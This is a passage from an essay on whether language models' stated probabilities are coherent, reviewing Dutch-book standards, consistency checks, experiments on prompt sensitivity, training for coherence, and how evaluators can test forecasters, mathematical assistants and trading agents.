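Forecasts of real events show the same pattern as the stock returns. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024), Paleka and colleagues built ten checks that link related questions through negation, conjunction, conditional probability and similar relations. According to Andrews's summary, they found substantial violations even in models that reasoned at length, and forecasters with more consistent answers were more accurate. They measure inconsistency by how much an adviser could be guaranteed to improve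 a forecaster's score without knowing the outcomes, so this measure too has a built-in link to accuracy.

In *Probability Contracts*, Chen and Li (2026) found that the more accurate of two systems can be the less coherent, as Reason and colleagues had found with tabular models. Chen and Li generated 1,000 small artificial populations for which a program could compute every probability exactly. They compared four systems, including Jev, a commercial service that returns probabilities instead of text, and Kev, a smaller open model with a similar purpose. Kev was more accurate than Jev when the systems gave probabilities for all the categories at once. But when asked about an event and its complement separately, Kev gave two probabilities whose sum differed from 1 by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.09 for Jev.

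Chen and Li also measured how much of a system's error can be detected from the disagreement between its answers to two forms of the same question. In one example, the correct probability was 0.694. Jev answered 0.84 to a yes-or-no question and 0.97 when the same question offered two options. Because the answers differed by 0.13, their average error had to be at least 0.065. It was actually 0.21, because both answers were too high. Across the four systems, the minimum error implied by the disagreement was between 11% and 52% of the actual average error.

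So a large gap is a good reason to check an answer, but a small gap is weak evidence that the answer is right. None of these correlations shows that making a model more coherent would make it more accurate.

### Whether the answers come from one reasoner

De Finetti's argument applies to the prices set by a single reasoner. Two people can reasonably put the chance of rain at 70% and 40%, even though an opponent who trades with both can profit from the difference. So an evaluator who finds conflicting answers in separate sessions with a language model needs a reason to attribute them to one reasoner.

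Details that should not matter can make a model less coherent. Andrews and Sarkar added a short note from the person asking, such as "I had coffee this morning, by the way" or a remark that their phone battery was at 70%. Most of the notes they tried made GPT-OSS-120B significantly less coherent, and the worst raised the profit a bettor could guarantee against it about tenfold. The two largest increases came from a note expressing optimism and one reporting a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

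Responding to the gut feeling is partly defensible. The same note accompanied every question, so in one session the person felt there was a 70% chance of a rise, and in another a 70% chance of no rise. A reasoner who treated each feeling as slight evidence would have different information in the two sessions, so their prices would not need to add up to 1. This does not justify responding to the coffee or the phone battery, which are not evidence for either answer.

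The stock test already followed Andrews's advice to fix a role for each batch of questions, since it told the model that it was a forecaster, but the conflicts still appeared.

Asking related questions together removes nearly all the incoherence. When Andrews and Sarkar listed all 14 events in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B became almost perfectly coherent. Putting each event next to its complement also helped, but pairing events with weaker connections reduced coherence. Filbry and colleagues found similar results with three models and 30 sets of forecasting questions. When the questions were asked in separate chats, more than half the sets allowed a sure loss for almost every combination of model and rule. When they were asked in one conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to a single set for Gemma-4-31B. They conclude that the models can apply the rules of probability but have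 no lasting set of beliefs shared across chats.

Coherence within one conversation is easier to achieve than it looks. A model that can see it gave an event a probability of 0.70 only has to subtract to give the complement 0.30, even if 0.70 was a poor estimate. Two conversations that begin with different questions can each be coherent and still contradict each other.

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, argues that the conflicts between separate conversations are unavoidable. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the system then outputs the likeliest word or draws one at random. (The units are really fragments of words.) When someone asks how likely an event is, the system therefore selects an answer that is likely to follow the question. Goldstein gives an example with two events, A and B, that exclude each other. The model divides its weight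 among three hypotheses about their chances, each of which is coherent:

| | Weight | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hypothesis | 0.4 | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second hypothesis | 0.3 | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third hypothesis | 0.3 | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| Likeliest answer | | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| Weighted average | | 21% | 25% | 46% |

The most likely answers for A and B come from the first hypothesis. The most likely answer for "A or B" is 30%, because the other two hypotheses both give 30% and have a combined weight of 0.6. If each bet pays $100, an opponent can sell the model bets on A and B for a total of $70, buy the bet on "A or B" from it for $30, and make $40 whatever happens. A person with the same uncertainty would report the weighted averages, which are coherent. Drawing answers at random is worse, since the model may then give different answers to the same question.

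The argument has two main assumptions. The first is that the probabilities of the words are consistent with what the words mean, so that the weights behind the answers about A and about "A or B" match. The second is that the model is unsure which number to write. Goldstein defends the second by noting that training rewards a model for spreading its probability over the varied ways people continue a text.

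That may describe a model trained only to imitate, but it fits current systems less well. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five attempts 95% of the time, under settings that allowed its answers to vary. So it was rarely unsure which number to write, and its small remaining incoherence must mostly have another source. A model that reasons before it answers can also work out the weighted average and then write "21%" with near certainty. Goldstein has identified a real way for answers to conflict, but "never" seems too strong.

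Goldstein accepts that a model can be coherent within a single conversation, where each answer can take account of earlier ones. On this view, the reasoner with beliefs might be the conversation itself, and would exist only until the conversation ends. The standard of coherence would then apply to each conversation separately, though customers could still profit by comparing quotes from different conversations.

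Dragonevskiy reaches a related conclusion without Goldstein's assumption about how systems select words. Suppose half the writers in a body of text assert a statement and half deny it, and that 80% of those who assert it write formally while 80% of those who deny it write casually. A perfect imitator learns these proportions, so it predicts agreement with probability 0.8 when asked about the statement in formal language and 0.2 when asked in casual language. An opponent can use formal language to sell it a bet that pays 1 if the statement is true for 0.80, then use casual language to buy the same bet back for 0.20. The payouts cancel, so the opponent gains 0.60 whether or not the statement is true. In general, if the two probabilities are (1 + ρ)/2 and (1 − ρ)/2, the gain is ρ. More data or a larger model would not remove this gain, because the imitation is already perfect.

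Style is evidence about which author is writing, so an imitator should use it to predict text. Dragonevskiy agrees that the resulting probabilities are right as predictions of the text, but they are wrong as answers to a user, whose free choice of style is no evidence about whether the statement is true. Training does not specify which changes of style leave the question the same, so an evaluator must decide, preferably before the test. The evaluator can then fairly treat differences in the model's probabilities across those equivalent forms as incoherence.

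The theorem is about training by imitation alone, and developers train their models further before release. To see how much incoherence remains after that further training, Dragonevskiy tested four small instruction-trained models with questions in Russian and English. Within a single format, the median guaranteed profit was at most 0.024, below the 0.05 threshold that Dragonevskiy had set in advance for abandoning the project. Across the two formats, the average profit was 0.15 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.02 for one with 3 billion and 0.06 for one with 7 billion. The conflicts were concentrated where the largest model was probably unsure of the facts. It was coherent about capital cities, but on the heights of mountains the median profit was 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of bets. Dragonevskiy concedes that this pattern fits the theorem but does not test it,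 because it was found afterwards.

The method of reading a probability from a model also matters. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, asked Qwen3.8-27B whether a label applied to a text and, separately, whether it did not. They took one set of answers from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the model's next word, and another from the percentages it wrote out.

| System and method | Average distance of the two prices from a total of 1 | Guaranteed profit per unit staked |
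|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, next-word probabilities | 0.293 | 0.147 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written percentages | 0.122 | 0.061 |
| Jev | 0.064 | 0.032 |

The next-word probabilities tended to be too low and the written percentages too high. In 196 of 480 cases, the next-word probabilities were low enough to reject both a statement and its negation. A single figure for the model's incoherence therefore partly reflects the method used to measure it. The choice of method can also matter to users. In the test by Chen and Li, the penalty was 1 for a wrong answer and 0.10 for passing the question to someone else, so answering was better only with a probability of at least 0.90. Jev's probabilities of 0.84 and 0.97 were about the same event, but the first led to passing and the second to answering. The two forms of question led to different actions in 33% of cases.

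### Training for coherence

The simplest remedy is to adjust the model's answers without changing the model. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* describes a program that asks a forecaster about a question and its logical relatives, then adjusts the answer to remove the conflict. The adjusted answers can still be incoherent with one another. Suppose the forecaster gives "rain" 0.6, "no rain" 0.5 and "it is false that there will be no rain" 0.7. If someone asks about rain, the program averages 0.6 with the 0.5 implied by the "no rain" answer, giving 0.55. If someone asks about no rain, it averages 0.5 with the 0.3 implied by the double negative, giving 0.40. The two adjusted probabilities add up to 0.95 instead of 1. The repair therefore depends on how closely the forecaster's probability for a double negative matches its probability for the original statement.

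Dragonevskiy moved a small model's answers to the nearest coherent ones. This raised the share of correct answers by 8.5 percentage points for statements paired with their negations, but lowered it by 3.3 points for statements in two formats. The drop doesn't contradict the accuracy theorem, which guarantees a lower squared error but not more answers on the right side of 50%.

Dragonevskiy then trained the model with 1.5 billion parameters, partly on true and false facts and partly with a penalty equal to the largest profit a betting opponent could guarantee by betting on two of its answers. Four runs greatly reduced the conflict between statements and their negations, but in two of them the model's accuracy on questions that require a chain of comparisons fell to chance. Dragonevskiy found two forms of collapse. In one, every probability was near 0.5. In the other, the probabilities were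 extreme and consistent with one another but had nothing to do with the truth. Neither incurs a penalty, because the opponent can guarantee a profit only when probabilities conflict.

The cure was a third term, the squared error on statements whose truth the evaluator knows. With this calibration term and a weaker betting penalty, eight of ten runs were stable, and accuracy on new facts was 85%, compared with 83% for training on facts alone. Dragonevskiy also trained a version without the betting penalty, to find out which term was responsible:

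| Guaranteed profit per unit staked | Before training | Facts only | Facts and calibration | Facts, calibration and betting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement and its negation (median) | 0.237 | 0.282 | 0.118 | 0.0015 |
| Same statement in two formats (average) | 0.097 | 0.116 | 0.137 | 0.041 |

The calibration term explains part of the improvement for negations, but only the betting penalty helped with changes of format. That agrees with the theorem about imitation, since no other term compares the same statement in two contexts. The improvement also extended to an inference that the penalty never covered, from "A is larger than B" and "B is larger than C" to "A is larger than C". A second family of models gave similar results.

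The questions came from a few templates, and the largest model had only 7 billion parameters. At that size, one run in four collapsed until Dragonevskiy changed the settings. Overconfidence can also make the larger models look more coherent on this test. The 7-billion-parameter model was nearly coherent within each format before any training, partly because it gave almost every statement a probability close to 0 or 1. Evaluators should therefore report how extreme the answers are as well as how coherent they are.

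Other training aims to make a model's reports about itself match its behaviour. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models learn to simulate 100 named coins, each with its own bias, by writing out sequences of heads and tails. The model must also report each coin's bias, and its reward is the logarithm of the probability that the report gives to the flips it produced. If it wrote 70 heads in 100 flips, a report of 0.7 gets the highest reward. Earlier models could learn roughly which way a coin was biased but had trouble stating the exact bias. This training addresses a lack of self-knowledge, the fault in Mahtani's example of Charlotte, who misjudged her own credence.

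Training on outcomes can also reduce incoherence indirectly, because by the accuracy theorem a reward for accuracy can push a model towards coherence. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025), researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters on the results of past forecasting questions, then applied the ten checks of Paleka and colleagues. Violations fell by 15% overall. They fell by 75% for conjunctions, 67% for events that follow from one another and 33% for rewordings, but rose for negations, which test the simplest rule. In Dragonevskiy's experiment, training on facts alone also made conflicts between statements and their negations slightly worse.

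## One set of answers judged by each standard

Suppose a language model gives the following answers on the same morning:

- 0.6 for "it will rain tomorrow" and 0.5 for "it will not rain tomorrow".
- 0.5 for "this digit of pi is even", where the digit is far beyond any that anyone can compute.
- 0 for "both of the hospital's backup generators will fail tomorrow", which is unlikely but possible.
- A range of 0.2 to 0.9 for an open conjecture, so that the model will pay at most 0.2 for a bet on it and sell one for no less than 0.9.

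The first four rows of the table give the guaranteed loss per unit staked. The last row gives the squared error once the answer is known. For the range, this is the average of the squared errors at its two ends.

| Standard | Rain: 0.6 and 0.5 | Even digit: 0.5 | Generators: 0 | Conjecture: 0.2 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical coherence | 0.05 | 0.50 | None | 0.10 if the axioms prove it, 0.20 if they refute it |
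| Strict coherence | 0.05 | 0.50 | None, but a possible loss with no possible gain | Same as classical |
| Hacking's standard (worlds the model has not ruled out) | 0.05 | None | None | None |
| Bounded bettor | 0.05 in each round | None | None in any one round | None before a proof appears |
| Squared error | 0.41 or 0.61 | 0.25 | 0 or 1 | 0.325 or 0.425 |

The rain prices lead to a sure loss under any standard that treats "it will not rain" as the negation of "it will rain", although under the bounded-bettor criterion this is a failure only if the model keeps making the mistake. The prices would be safe in the logic of paradox, where both bets can pay. They would also be safe if the model would sell at 0.6 and 0.5 but not buy. They would then describe a range of 0.5 to 0.6 for the probability of rain, so an evaluator should check that the model would buy at these prices too.

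By the classical standard, the model's answers about the digit are ten times as incoherent as its answers about the rain. When Andrews and Sarkar combined questions about two separate stocks, the degree of incoherence was the larger of the two individual degrees. The model's single-number answers therefore have a combined degree of 0.5, and correcting the rain prices would not change it. With Hacking's worlds, the combined degree is 0.05, and the same correction would reduce it to 0.

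Only strict coherence forbids outright a probability of 0 that both generators fail. The bounded-bettor criterion allows a price of 0 on any particular day, but the price of a sentence that the axioms leave undecided can't converge to 0. Under squared error, the 0 gets a perfect score every day until both generators fail.

The range for the conjecture looks safe however the conjecture turns out, and it is safe in the worlds the model has left open, where a bet bought for 0.2 may pay 1 and one sold for 0.9 may pay nothing. Under the classical standard, the range still leads to a loss if the axioms settle the conjecture, because it includes neither 0 nor 1, but the loss is smaller than the 0.5 lost on the digit.

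### A cheap digit and an unopened proof

Now suppose the question is whether the 1,000th decimal digit of pi, which is 9, is even. A model that can run a short program could find this out in a fraction of a second, but this one still gives "even" a probability of 0.5.

The classical verdict is the same as for the remote digit, because both digits are fixed. Hacking's verdict is also the same, because the model has not ruled out the worlds where the digit is even. Pettigrew would instead apply Good's theorem about the value of information and fault the model for not thinking. Suppose someone offers the model a bet for 0.40 that pays 1 if the digit is even. If the model accepts at once, it expects to gain 0.10. If it computes the digit first and buys only if the digit is even, it expects to gain 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.30. It should therefore compute the digit unless doing so costs more than 0.20. The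 same answer is sensible for the remote digit, because the model has no practical way to compute it.

Pettigrew also gives a version of the theorem for accuracy, which needs no bet. Computing the digit reduces the model's expected squared error from 0.25 to 0, and someone has to decide how much computing time that gain justifies. An advantage of this approach is that it needs no general line between obvious and obscure logical truths. The verdict depends on how much effort the reasoning would take for the particular reasoner, so a model that can run programs and one that can't may deserve different verdicts for the same probability of 0.5.

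The bounded-bettor verdict does change, at least for a series of such questions. Garrabrant and colleagues showed that the price of "even" must approach 0.5 if no trader can predict the digits. But if the question on day n is about the nth digit, a program can compute the answer in polynomial time, so the price of the true answer must approach 1. A model that stays at 0.5 loses 0.50 per unit staked in every round.

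Similarly, suppose somebody has settled the conjecture and published the result in a form that a computer can check. The model has the file and a proof checker, and has been told that the file contains either a proof or a refutation, but it repeats its range of 0.2 to 0.9 without checking the file. The classical verdict is again the same as before publication, and there is still no sure loss under Hacking's standard.

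To decide whether the model should have looked, we can use Pettigrew's rule for credences that several sets of weights could produce. Investigation is compulsory if it is worth its cost under all of them. Suppose someone offers a bet on the conjecture for 0.50:

| Probability of the conjecture | Expected gain without checking | Expected gain after checking | Value of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 (declines the bet) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
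| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

Checking is worth at least 0.05 at every probability in the range that the model might assign to the conjecture. The model should therefore run the checker if doing so uses resources worth less than that.

If the model ran the checker, found a proof and still offered to sell at 0.9, it would face a sure loss of 0.10 by Hacking's standard, because it would have ruled out every world in which the conjecture is false. Once the proof is on the public list, a bounded bettor can buy at 0.9 every day and gain 0.10 each time, whether or not the model has run the checker.

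### Every practical test depends on what the tester knows

To apply the classical standard to the remote digit, an evaluator has to give the linear program that finds the best set of bets a list of possible worlds. In the test Andrews proposes, the evaluator can write out the list because it built the events. It can't do this for the digit, because the classical standard requires the digit to be even in every world on the list or odd in every one, and the evaluator doesn't know which.

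It is sensible to include worlds of both kinds, and the program then finds no guaranteed loss on the digit. A colleague who knew the digit would delete the worlds with the wrong value, run the same program on the same answers and find a loss of 0.5. In practice, a test of classical coherence is therefore a version of Hacking's standard that uses the worlds left open by the evaluator rather than by the model.

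If the evaluator includes impossible worlds, the program may underestimate the loss, but any loss it finds is real. Leaving out a possible world is riskier, because the program may report a loss that isn't guaranteed. Suppose a model gives a 0.48 chance that a share will rise tomorrow and a 0.47 chance that it will fall. An evaluator who forgets that the price may not change will calculate a guaranteed loss of 0.025 per unit staked, although the model has sensibly left 0.05 for that case.

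Andrews and Sarkar took care to avoid this mistake. Their four ranges cover every possible return without overlapping. For forecasts years ahead, they told the model to assume the share would still be trading, because a share that no longer trades has no return and so fits none of the ranges.

Andrews guarantees that a model that passes can't fail a further test of the same answers, but only for a fixed list of worlds, and a new theorem can shorten the list. Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and B a probability of 0.4, and the evaluator knows of no connection between them. The model passes, but if a mathematician later proves that A entails B, an opponent can use the same answers to gain at least 0.15 per unit staked.

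The model may even have known about the entailment when it answered. If so, its answers were incoherent by Hacking's standard too, but the evaluator could not detect this. This problem will grow as models prove more theorems that their evaluators haven't seen. An evaluator may also know of an entailment that the model has not discovered, and a failed test may then show only that the model lacks some mathematics.

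### What each standard needs, catches and misses

| Standard | What the evaluator needs | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical coherence, or the degree of incoherence | The logical relations between the statements | Conflicts between answers, before any outcome is known | Answers that agree but are wrong, and conflicts that depend on logic the evaluator doesn't know |
| Strict coherence | The same, plus unrounded answers | Certainty about anything still possible | A probability of 0.000001 that should be 0.1 |
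| Hacking's standard | A record of what the model has worked out, and the cost of working out more | Failure to use its own conclusions and, given the costs, neglect of cheap reasoning | Overconfidence about questions the model has not examined |
| Bounded bettor | A computing budget, a set of betting strategies and a long series of questions that get settled | Failure to learn a pattern | Any single bad answer |
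| Ranges that avoid sure loss | Two prices for each bet, the logical relations, and a model of how the opponent will trade | Buying prices that are too high in combination | Ranges too wide to be useful |
| Scores and actual losses | Many outcomes | Inaccuracy and overconfidence | Rare disasters, distant events, and conflicts that nobody has exploited yet |

Some of these requirements are much harder to meet than others. An evaluator can write down the logical relations between a few invented events in minutes. But there may be no record of everything a language model has worked out, because a model can reason without writing down its steps. A log of the tools it has used can provide part of that record.

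### Forecasters, mathematical assistants and agents with opponents

People who use a weather or market forecaster act on its individual answers, and most of the outcomes are soon known. A proper score should therefore carry the most weight.

Selecting for coherence alone could even make forecasts worse. GPT-OSS-120B became less coherent when Andrews and Sarkar named the company behind a share, and also when they added a news headline about the company. An evaluator who chose prompts for coherence alone would leave out the name and the news, although both could help a forecaster. Coherence tests are more useful for forecasts that will take years to resolve, and for finding conflicts, such as the one between the rain prices, before anyone relies on the answers. For events as rare as the generator failure, checking for answers of 0 is also useful.

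A mathematical assistant needs a different test, because even the sensible 0.5 for the remote digit fails the classical standard. Hacking's standard, combined with Pettigrew's rule about when to think, comes much closer to what users want. The assistant should be certain of what its proof checker has confirmed, use the checker when doing so takes little computation, and keep its other credences consistent with the logical relations it knows.

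An evaluator shouldn't wait for the long run to test the last of these. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a reasoner that assigns probability 1 to both "the program outputs 0" and "the program outputs 1" until it has time to run the program, and then corrects itself. Such a reasoner can be coherent in the limit, but it would be useless as an assistant, and an evaluator can find the fault immediately by comparing the two answers.

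None of these standards determines how much the assistant should change its credence in response to evidence short of a proof. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, and they asked how large the increase should be. An evaluator can address that question only by scoring credences in many statements that are later settled.

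A sure loss is most dangerous for an agent that trades or negotiates with adversaries, because its opponents choose the questions and can repeat a profitable trade. At the model's rain prices, an opponent who sells it 10,000 bets on each statement makes 1,000. The agent can protect itself with a margin on every price, buying for less than its credence and selling for more. The theorem that Andrews and Sarkar use equates the guaranteed profit with the largest correction needed. It also implies that, if the margin is the same on every price, the smallest one that removes every sure loss equals the degree of incoherence, because the coherent prices nearest to the agent's own then fall between its buying and selling prices for every statement.

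For the rain, the margin is 0.05. The agent buys the two bets for 0.55 and 0.45, which add up to 1. For the remote digit, the classical margin is 0.5, which gives a range of 0 to 1, so the agent in effect refuses to trade. That policy is right if an opponent might have a much faster computer, but unnecessary if everybody is equally ignorant of the digit. The agent's designers therefore need to estimate what its opponents can compute.

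They also need to consider what opponents can bring about. An agent with a price of 0 on the generator failure would give away bets on it, and anyone who collected enough of them would have a motive to sabotage the generator. Strict coherence matters little for most forecasts but is important here, although a price of 0.000001 would give almost as little protection as a price of 0.

Opponents will search for weaknesses, so an evaluator should too. Andrews suggests having a second model propose new questions based on the first model's earlier mistakes. The evaluator should also test which trades the agent makes, because an opponent profits from those trades regardless of the probabilities the agent reports. Andrews cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues in which language models' stated probabilities did not fully explain their choices.

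Andrews would test beliefs and choices together by giving a model a budget to divide among claims that each pay out in one state of the world, then repeating the exercise at different prices. Suppose a claim that pays 1 if it rains costs the same as one that pays 1 if it stays dry, and the agent buys more of the second. If it values money equally in either weather, it is acting as though the probability of rain is at most 0.5. An opponent should then base its trades on those purchases and ignore the reported 0.6.
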